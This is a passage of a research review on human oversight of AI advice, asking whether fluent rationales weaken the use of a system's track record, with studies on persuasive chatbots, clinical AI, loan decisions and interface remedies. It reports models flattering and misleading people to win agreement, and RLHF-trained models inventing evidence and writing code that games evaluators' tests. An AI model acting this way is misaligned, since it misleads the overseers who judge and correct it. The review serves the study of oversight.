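After Experiment 1, Jones and colleagues suggested that a model might use language to obscure its poor record. That would explain why 61% of people followed the always-wrong advisor, but so would persuasion that outweighs the record without hiding it. If conversation is persuasive enough, a bad record can greatly reduce the advisor's influence and still leave most people convinced, especially on a question where they were close to guessing. The record changed the odds of switching by a factor of 12, so it was not well hidden.

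Experiment 1 alone could not show whether fluent language masks a bad record, because everyone in it had conversations. In Experiment 3, a bad record did not reduce the influence of hints more than that of conversations, as it should have if fluent language masked the record. Fluent language also does not explain why people failed to learn the record without feedback, since the students who saw only hints failed too. Jones and colleagues conclude that the results fit two separate, additive effects: conversation makes any advisor more persuasive, and people who get feedback learn how far to trust the advisor's answers, with or without conversation.

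Crowding out could still occur in settings unlike their experiment. The students in the conversation groups heard arguments throughout, so those with the always-wrong advisor learned both that its answers were wrong and that its arguments were worthless. Someone who reads "correct in 40% of cases" next to a fluent rationale has no such experience with the system's arguments. A better test would let everyone learn the advisor's record from hints without arguments, then add arguments only on the last question.

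Conversation also differs from a written rationale in that it can win people over by means other than reasons. The researchers classified what the models said in each conversation and checked which kinds of statements were associated with success. Flattery predicted success, while calculations and appeals to scientific principles did not. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the opening message complimented the participant. Misleading statements were also associated with success, though less clearly. These are correlations, and people who were already coming around may have received more compliments, although the analysis of opening messages accounted for how the participant had begun. An AI system's written explanation of a diagnosis or a piece of code has fewer opportunities to flatter, so it may add less persuasion.

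The records were also extreme. An always-wrong advisor gives people a strong reason to keep their own answers, and Experiment 3 did not include an advisor that was right half the time, which would have given them no such reason. The influence of a more ordinary bad record might be easier to crowd out. Participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university and earned nothing for correct answers, so they may have put less effort into keeping track than an overseer would.

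### Human advisors

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants and had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online. Everyone got feedback, and the advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, people's average confidence in their original answers was 90%.

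| | Switched, advisor always right before | Switched, advisor right half the time before | Effect of the better record on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% | × 7.4 |
| Human | 51% | 45% | × 1.3 |

The better record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the human advisors (p = 0.002). If persuasive language weakened the influence of a track record, a better record should have helped GPT-5 less, because GPT-5 was more persuasive. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with it 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisors. It was already ahead in the first conversation, before either had a record.

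People noticed how often the human advisors were right. They thought advisors who were always right made fewer errors than those who were right half the time (2.8 compared with 4.0 out of 7), and the ratings for GPT-5 were similar (2.4 and 4.0). But the better record raised people's willingness to follow GPT-5 in a real situation from 4.0 to 5.4, while the rise for human advisors, from 3.8 to 4.3, was smaller and not significant.

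Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people may expect machines to behave consistently, and so take a machine's past performance as a better guide to its next answer. But participants did not know whether their advisor was human. Nearly all of those who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. If expectations about machines were the whole explanation, many of the human advisors should have benefited from them too.

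The other explanation is that the human advisors defended right answers badly. Human advisors who were assigned a right answer made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Someone who hears an argument like that may think the advisor's earlier successes were luck. Poor reasons would then crowd out a good record, which is the reverse of the usual worry about AI explanations.

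GPT-5 also never gave up its position in its 702 conversations, whereas GPT-4.5 had done so in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer to one of the questions used in Experiment 4. When a system backs down after someone challenges a false claim, people get a clue to its reliability even without feedback, but people talking to GPT-5 did not get that clue.

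## From study participants to people who oversee AI systems

Most people in these experiments had little at stake and no special knowledge of the subject. Clinicians who use AI to diagnose patients, reviewers who approve an agent's work and raters whose judgments train a model are in a different position. Clinicians offer the best test of whether knowing the subject protects people from a persuasive explanation.

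### Does expertise protect people?

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with a model's help. The participants were trained to read such images but were not specialist radiologists. The model suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

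Overall accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. But when the model was wrong, participants were right 6.2 points less often with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less often than with both.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the suggestion was wrong but its explanation scored relatively well, participants agreed with the suggestion 10.1 percentage points more often with the written explanation than without one. An explanation can accurately describe a shadow on the lung but give the wrong conclusion, so a doctor who checks only the description may be reassured.

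Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied lay people as well as doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a different title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first part, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 images each person saw. The 2025 preprint gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judgments made without AI:

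| What lay people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap added | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with seeing the bare prediction, people scored 4.8 points higher with the written explanation when the AI was right and 6.5 points lower when it was wrong. The explanation helped on average only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same for less accurate systems, written explanations would do more harm than good below an accuracy of about 58%. For the medical students in Wuhan, that threshold was 44%.

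In the second part, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. But without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has deferred to the AI, but her score stays the same.

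Xu and colleagues also found that medical students deferred to the AI more often than doctors did on this task. But they counted a participant as deferential if that person got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Less skilled people will meet that criterion more often even if they ignore the AI.

Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news report on the study, notes that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone, but chance could easily explain their 8-point advantage over clinicians who read written explanations (p = 0.27). Doctors also tended to defer more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making a diagnosis, especially if it came with a written explanation. Reviewers of an agent's work are usually in the same position as doctors who see the suggestion first, because they see the finished work without first attempting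 the task themselves.

Specialists who are usually right have more correct answers to lose if an AI system misleads them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone and then saw the answers of CORA, a system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors rated whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but their reactions to CORA's answers depended heavily on the citations.

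| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues stress the 15 cases in which doctors gave up a right answer, apparently because a citation supported a wrong one. The numbers are small, and doctors already convinced by the wrong answer may have read its citations generously. Still, specialist knowledge did not make these doctors immune to misleading citations.

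It is less clear that they relied on CORA too much. In the 144 disagreements where a citation seemed supportive, the doctors ended up right 101 times. They would have been right 121 times if they had always switched. Even without supportive citations, always switching would have given 50 right answers out of 75, compared with the 40 they achieved. (These counts leave out cases where the doctor and CORA were both wrong.)

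CORA was right about 88% of the time on the 192 questions that three doctors rated. The published percentages imply that most raters thought the citations supported 85% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, which makes support 1.9 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. If a system that was right only 40% of the time had equally informative citations, a supportive citation would raise the chance that its answer was right to just 55%. A doctor who trusted that citation as much as CORA's deserved would make many more mistakes.

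Some specialists have done better with explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who read the reasoning followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw the plain diagnosis, so the reasoning did not noticeably make them accept more errors.

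Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference and still found an advantage for the reasoning, but that advantage was not significant in the cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong.

A third group saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. These radiologists followed the top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. So explaining several options does not always make people more critical, although it seemed to help students with the LSAT questions. The rates are hard to compare between formats because the wrong diagnoses differed.

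Other results with experienced people are mixed too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone.

By contrast, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research on 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The research suggests that people may make worse decisions when a system explains its recommendation than when it gives only the recommendation.

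None of the clinical experiments compared systems that had good track records with systems that had bad ones, so they can't show whether experts still use a system's track record after reading its rationale.

### Stakes and the wish not to know

An overseer should be more demanding when the stakes are higher. If accepting a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, she should accept only answers that are at least 95% likely to be right. If a system has been right 80% of the time, a rationale with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 raises the probability that its answer is right to only 85%, which is still too low. Unless she can check the rationale thoroughly, whether she can accept the answer without further work depends mostly on the system's track record.

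Stakes also affect motivation. A bonus made people in the maze experiments check more carefully, but accountability made dilution worse. Some incentives also give people a reason to avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with help from an AI that predicted default. When explanations showed that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers, participants more often overrode its most profitable recommendation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations.

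*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's account of the December 2025 version of Chan's paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, people with the repayment bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip explanations than people whose pay was neutral. This gap almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of demographic ones.

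A second experiment removed the conflict over fairness. The AI had labeled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, since a label based on the gap would now be a mistake, but participants offered 25.6% less for it. Their offers rose only when the experimenter led them through the logic.

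An explanation can't persuade someone who never opens it, so experiments that show explanations to everyone may overstate their influence on people who use tools where explanations appear only after a click. People who don't click also miss any flaw that the explanation would have exposed. Agents and chatbots usually give their reasons in the same text as their answers, which makes the reasons much harder to avoid.

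### Time per case

Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study spent an average of 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds on one with a written explanation. The extra seven seconds are enough to read a sentence or two but hardly enough to check them against the image.

Reviewers of agents may have even less time relative to the work. A researcher at OpenAI who spent two hours a day reviewing that day's agent output, which amounts to 5.7 workdays, would have one minute to review every 23 minutes of work.

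A system's track record should count for more when someone has no time to check its rationale, because an unchecked rationale is weaker evidence. A mathematician who skims a long proof, for example, may get almost no evidence from it, even if a week of study would make it almost conclusive.

### Feedback that comes late or never

Participants who learned the right answer after each case could discover that an advisor was bad, but many overseers can't, because they learn the right answer for only some cases or for none. A laboratory may tell a dermatologist whether a mole she removed was cancerous, but she may never find out about the moles she left alone. A code reviewer hears about faults that cause visible failures, and a rater may get no feedback.

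Partial feedback makes a system look better than it is. Suppose a reviewer approves 100 pieces of code, 20 of which are faulty, and learns about only five of the faulty ones. From what she has seen, the system appears to be 95% accurate, but its true accuracy is 80%. Even if she gives this record the weight it seems to deserve, she will trust the system too much.

Explanations can also distort what people learn about a system's accuracy. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each type of explanation came from a different model, although all four models were equally accurate. Participants later judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with written explanations. A persuasive explanation may therefore mislead an overseer about the answer in front of her and, later, about how often the system has been right.

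### When approval trains the model

A rater's mistakes also shape a model's later answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The first model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This rewards approval, which depends on more than accuracy:

approval rate = (share of answers that are right × acceptance of right answers) + (share that are wrong × acceptance of wrong answers)

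Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. The model could raise this to 72.5% by getting 81% of answers right. It could also stay at 50% accuracy and defend its wrong answers better, so that raters accept 65% of them. Training on rater approval rewards both changes equally, and on hard problems the second may be easier. The second change would leave the model's track record the same but reduce the likelihood ratio of a rater's acceptance from 2 to 1.2.

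A model's track record would not help a rater choose between two of its answers, because the record is the same for both. She can base her choice only on the answers and the reasons given for them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Evaluators judged work from the pre-RLHF and post-RLHF versions of each model without knowing which version had produced it. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

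The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward based on people's judgments of arguments on the same kind of task, and the other used a reward based on the preferences of chatbot users in general.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
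| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators did worse than chance when judging the model trained with the task-specific reward. They used the full three minutes for questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort.

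The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed every such test but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program failed an evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem and that the danger is smaller for work that a computer can check completely.

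The size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and three minutes was not enough to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests rather than for winning human approval, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similar tests. More capable models give fewer wrong answers, but they can also argue for those answers more skillfully.

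### Who receives the accuracy figure

The European Union's AI Act gives different evidence to the organization that uses a high-risk system (the "deployer"), the person who oversees it and the people it affects.

| Who | What they should receive | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, in the instructions for use | 13 and 15 |
| Overseer | The means to understand the system's abilities and limits and to stay aware of automation bias | 14 |
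| Affected person | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | 86 |

Article 13, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, requires the instructions to be clear and comprehensible to deployers. But a hospital could keep them in a manual that its radiologists never open. Article 14 protects overseers less directly. A general warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking, doesn't tell anyone how far to trust a particular system. An overseer who heeds the warning but has no figure for the system's reliability might distrust a good system as much as a bad one.

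The rules on accuracy and oversight do not apply yet. The amended *Article 113* postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*, to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities' procedures.

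The right to an explanation seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list it as an exception. However, the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed, so it is unclear what people can demand before December 2027.

Ankolekar (2026) argues in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that the EU AI Act gives patients legal grounds to seek explanations but doesn't specify what a meaningful one requires in clinical practice. Article 86 covers only the stand-alone systems on the Act's list, while much medical AI counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device. The EU's data protection law gives patients a separate right to information about decisions made solely by machines, but a doctor's involvement may weaken their claim to it.

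An explanation for the patient does little to help the doctor judge the system. Ankolekar notes that clinicians typically receive scores and recommendations without reasoning, and that a clinician who has already deferred to a system may pass on its conclusion. A duty to explain decisions could even encourage hospitals to buy systems that write fluent reasons, whether or not those reasons help anyone catch mistakes.

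The National Law Review reports that the list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Reviewing an agent's code or rating a chatbot's answers would usually fall outside these areas, so the people who do that work will see a system's track record only if their employer or the system's developer chooses to show it to them.

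## Interfaces and procedures that keep the track record in use

An overseer may accept too many wrong answers because she doesn't know the system's track record, because she overrates its rationales, or because a rationale makes her give less weight to a record she knows. Only the last is crowding out, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing about the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides existing remedies for overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help people understand how reliable a system is. Researchers have mostly tested both kinds by counting how many wrong answers people accept from a single system, a method that can't detect crowding out.

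### Showing the record at the point of decision

Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess how likely inmates are to reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, report that only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials don't see this figure when they use the system, so they can't weigh it when deciding whether to accept an assessment. They disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, but this doesn't prove overreliance, because that rate covers all of its assessments, not just the high-risk ones.

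The simplest remedy is to show the record for similar cases as a count next to the accept and reject buttons. RisCanvi's screen could read "Of the last 50 inmates with this classification, 9 reoffended." People seem to grasp counts more easily than percentages, as the "5 out of 10" result suggested, and a count also shows how many cases the rate is based on. Placing the count next to the buttons keeps it in view however long the rationale is.

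Accuracy figures affect what people accept, but most of the evidence is for figures shown without rationales. A low figure also leads people to reject some right answers. Suppose it lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points. For every 100 answers from a system that is right 40% of the time, people would reject four more right answers and six more wrong ones. If the system were actually right 80% of the time, they would reject eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. An outdated figure, or one for the wrong kind of case, could therefore do more harm than good.

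Quick feedback lets overseers learn a system's track record from experience. In the experiments with persuasive chatbots, arguments did not measurably weaken the influence of a record learned this way. No other remedy discussed here has been tested with both good and bad records, with and without arguments.

In ordinary work, someone has to find out what the right answers were. A team could have an expert recheck a random sample, including answers the overseer rejected, so that the sample doesn't consist only of failures that happened to come to light. Even a small sample can expose a bad system. If the team passed any system that got at least 13 of 20 rechecked answers right, it would wrongly pass a system with 40% accuracy about 2% of the time and wrongly fail one with 80% accuracy about 3% of the time.

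### Adding a dissenting argument

If people overrate a rationale because it argues for only one answer, an interface can add an argument for a different answer. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested this with the hotel reviews that Lai and Tan had used. Their 178 participants each judged 20 reviews with help from a classifier that labeled 12 of them correctly. One group saw only the labels, and another also saw highlighted words that supported each label. A third group saw the same highlights, followed by a second model's opposite label and its supporting words. A fourth group saw words for and against each label, all from the first model.

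People who saw the second model's dissent agreed with wrong labels significantly less often than people who saw only supporting words. They also did so less often than people who saw one model's evidence on both sides, so the benefit did not come just from having more to read. It may matter that the objection comes from a separate source, because when a single language model argued both sides of its answers to exam problems, the reduction in agreement with wrong answers could have been due to chance.

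Accuracy did not change significantly, which Reingold and colleagues count in favor of dissent. But on a question with two possible answers, rejecting a wrong label means answering correctly. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, people must have rejected one more correct label for every additional wrong label they rejected. This is worthwhile only where accepting a wrong label does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

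The supporting highlights had not increased agreement with wrong labels, so dissent seems to have made people more cautious in general rather than undoing a rationale's influence. The experiment did not test crowding out, because everyone saw the same labels and the researchers did not vary the classifier's record.

Knowing that two models disagree may be more useful than reading their arguments. The researchers used only reviews on which the models disagreed, about 10% of those available. A developer could count how often the first model is right when the second one disagrees, and show the overseer that figure. This would give her a track record for a narrower class of cases, which she could use without judging either argument.

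### Withholding explanations that are likely to mislead

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations selectively, since explanations helped their medical students when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. One rule would show an explanation only when the AI's confidence was above 85%. Another would show explanations only to less competent students. The researchers did not test either rule, but they calculated from their experiment that the first would raise accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and the second by 4.7, compared with 3.3 for explaining every answer.

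These figures are misleading because they cover only the cases that come with an explanation. Explanations would appear in 52% of cases under the confidence rule and for half of the students under the competence rule. The remaining cases would gain nothing, so the average gain over all cases would be about 2.3 points under either rule, which is less than the gain from explaining every case.

The confidence rule performs poorly because it hardly separates good advice from bad. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases where the rule would show an explanation, compared with 73% of all cases. A track record by type of task could separate them much better. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of monitoring tasks but only 25% of tasks involving serving code. If explanations had the same effects there as they had on the students, adding 6.3 points when the system was right and subtracting 4.9 when it was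 wrong, they would raise accuracy by 3.9 points on monitoring tasks and lower it by 2.1 on serving-code tasks. With equal numbers of each, showing explanations for every task would raise average accuracy by 0.9 points, while showing them only for monitoring tasks would raise it by 2.0.

Effects on prescriptions may not carry over to code, but the example shows what selective explanation needs to work. Selective explanation also avoids crowding out in an unusual way, because whether the overseer sees a rationale at all depends on the system's track record. However, correct answers in the unreliable class lose their explanations too. An overseer who could have checked those explanations loses the most, which is a reason to withhold only persuasive prose and to keep test results and source documents in view.

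### Judging before seeing the answer

Other remedies change only the timing of the evidence. The best-known study, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), tested *cognitive forcing*, meaning designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. Its 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

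Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others worked with one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
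| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the two effects nearly canceled out. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same rates would give 34% correct answers when people saw its suggestions immediately and 43% with forcing. People working alone would get 45%, so forcing would recover most of the accuracy lost by using such a system, but people would do better still without it.

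The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that judging first works best. Agudo and colleagues directly tested the order of judging and seeing advice by asking people to judge criminal defendants from witness testimony with an AI's help. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies. Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice can also lead people to reject good advice.

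People may also be unwilling to put up with forcing designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective designs as the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, and *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a warning that users tend to abandon demanding systems in routine work. Buçinca and colleagues published milder ratings. Their participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but were about as willing to use them often.

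A bigger obstacle in AI oversight is that a reviewer who checks several days' worth of an agent's work each day can't do it all herself first. She could still commit to an estimate before reading the rationale, using only the type of task and the system's track record. The screen would then show her that estimate again when she decides, which may matter because people tend to shift toward whatever they read last, as Lopes's students did. This version of judging first would address crowding out directly, but it is an untested suggestion.

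### Support that adapts to trust

Constant warnings can lose their effect, so an interface might intervene only when the user seems to trust the system too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked lay people to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's advice, answered again and then learned the right answer. After each case, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

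Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they switched to its diagnosis after disagreeing with it. When the AI was wrong, they switched 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. When the AI was right, they refused to switch 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise.

The adaptive version showed a supporting explanation when trust was below 5 and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with the language model Llama 3.1 and 30 people per group, it had these effects when people had first disagreed with the model.

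| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Adaptation therefore reduced both kinds of mistake, unlike most of the remedies above. In other experiments, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance. Showing reasons for doubt in every case generally helped less than showing them only when trust was high.

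These comparisons are weaker than they look. Explanations can change people's later trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people or questions. The method also requires people to report their trust after every case. When the researchers tried instead to infer trust from people's behavior and the AI's results, their estimates correlated at most 0.51 with people's reports.

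A more basic problem is that the interface responds to the overseer's trust whether or not that trust is deserved. For a system that is right 40% of the time, low trust is appropriate, and a supporting explanation would push her toward answers that are usually wrong. The obvious fix is to compare her trust with the system's record. If she rates this system 8 out of 10, the interface should show her reasons for doubt, and if she rates it 4, the interface should not intervene. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's trustworthiness in future work.

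### Letting a formula combine the evidence

An overseer who knows the record and has judged the rationale fairly still has to combine them. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that would do this in three steps. The overseer first reads the case, makes a prediction and estimates how probable it is. She then sees the system's prediction, along with its recall and false-positive rate. Finally, the interface computes the probability that the prediction is right and provides a slider for changing her original estimate, so she can see how much it affects the result.

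Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. By moving the slider, a doctor would see that a flagged patient is more likely to be sick than healthy only if the patient's chance of being sick before the flag was above 10%. For the flag to make her 95% sure, that chance would have to be at least 68%. The interface asks for a probability rather than a level of confidence because Kahneman and Tversky found that weak evidence tends to lower people's confidence without changing their prediction.

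This proposal uses the base rate of the disease. To keep the system's record in use, the screen could start with the odds that the system is right, based on that record, and multiply them by the rationale's likelihood ratio. The ratio would have to come from counting how often convincing rationales accompany right and wrong answers. If the overseer entered her own inflated impression, the calculation would only make her mistake look scientific. The random rechecks described above could supply the count if reviewers also recorded which rationales they had found convincing.

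Double counting is another risk. A doctor's first estimate and the model's flag may both come from the same scan. If a shadow on that scan made both wrong, the formula counts one piece of bad evidence twice. She could avoid this by estimating how common the disease is among similar patients before she looks at the scan. Mikhaylova and colleagues have not tested their prototype, so nobody knows whether it reduces overreliance or how much good advice it would lead people to reject.

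### Combining independent judgments

People can also contribute judgments without reading the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When the advice came with explanations or similar help, the tree was still more accurate than people in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all involving the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of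 the time.

Most of the gain came from good advice that people would otherwise have rejected. When the AI was right and a person disagreed with it, people who saw its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree independently chose the same answer 71% of the time. The tree was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI wrongly disagreed with a person, people who saw its advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases difficult.

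Rationales can't crowd out the record in this procedure, because nobody reads them. But the procedure doesn't use the record either, since the AI gets one vote regardless of its accuracy. Compared with giving people advice, the tree raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for other systems, the tree would do worse than advice whenever the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. With an AI that was right 40% of the time, the tree would be about 3 points less accurate than advice.

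Berger and colleagues also give a formula for questions with two possible answers. If people are right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and they make their mistakes independently, then:

accuracy of the tree = pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The three terms cover the ways the tree can reach the right answer: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time, the tree is right 83% of the time with an 80%-accurate AI and 66% of the time with a 40%-accurate one. In general, the tree beats a single person only if the AI is right more than half the time.

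A system with 40% accuracy can be more useful when there are many possible answers than when there are two. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. With two options, they are both right in 24% of cases and both wrong in 24%, so an answer they agree on is only 50% likely to be right. With five options and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, they choose the same wrong answer in only 6% of cases, so an answer they agree on is 80% likely to be right. That figure would be lower if they tended to make the same mistakes.

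The procedure also takes a lot of human work. The first person has to do the task without help, and in the simulations 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

### Rules set in advance

An organization can decide which answers to accept before anyone reads a rationale. It can compare the system's record on each type of task with a set threshold. With a threshold of 50% and OpenAI's rates, it would accept monitoring reports and redo serving code. As long as people follow this rule, crowding out can't affect their decisions.

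The evidence for such rules is indirect. The confirmation tree's success suggests that a simple procedure can combine evidence better than people do case by case. So does the experiment on predicting honors graduates, where most people departed from a simple rule and did worse than if they had followed it. Neither study based its rule on an AI system's track record or tested it against a fluent rationale.

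A fixed rule can throw away good evidence about individual cases. If an organization rejects everything from a system that is right 40% of the time, it loses 40 right answers in every 100, including any that come with a valid proof. The rule therefore needs exceptions, and how well it works depends largely on which answers qualify. The table uses the rates from the earlier examples, in which 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come with convincing rationales, while 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones pass a rigorous check.

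| Rule for 100 answers from a 40%-accurate system | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 40 | 60 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |
| Reject unless the rationale is convincing | 36 | 48 |
| Reject unless the rationale passes the check | 36 | about 1 |

Making exceptions for convincing rationales lets most of the mistakes back in. If exceptions are limited to rationales that pass a rigorous check, the same 36 right answers are kept and almost no mistakes return. This resolves most of the objection where such checks exist.

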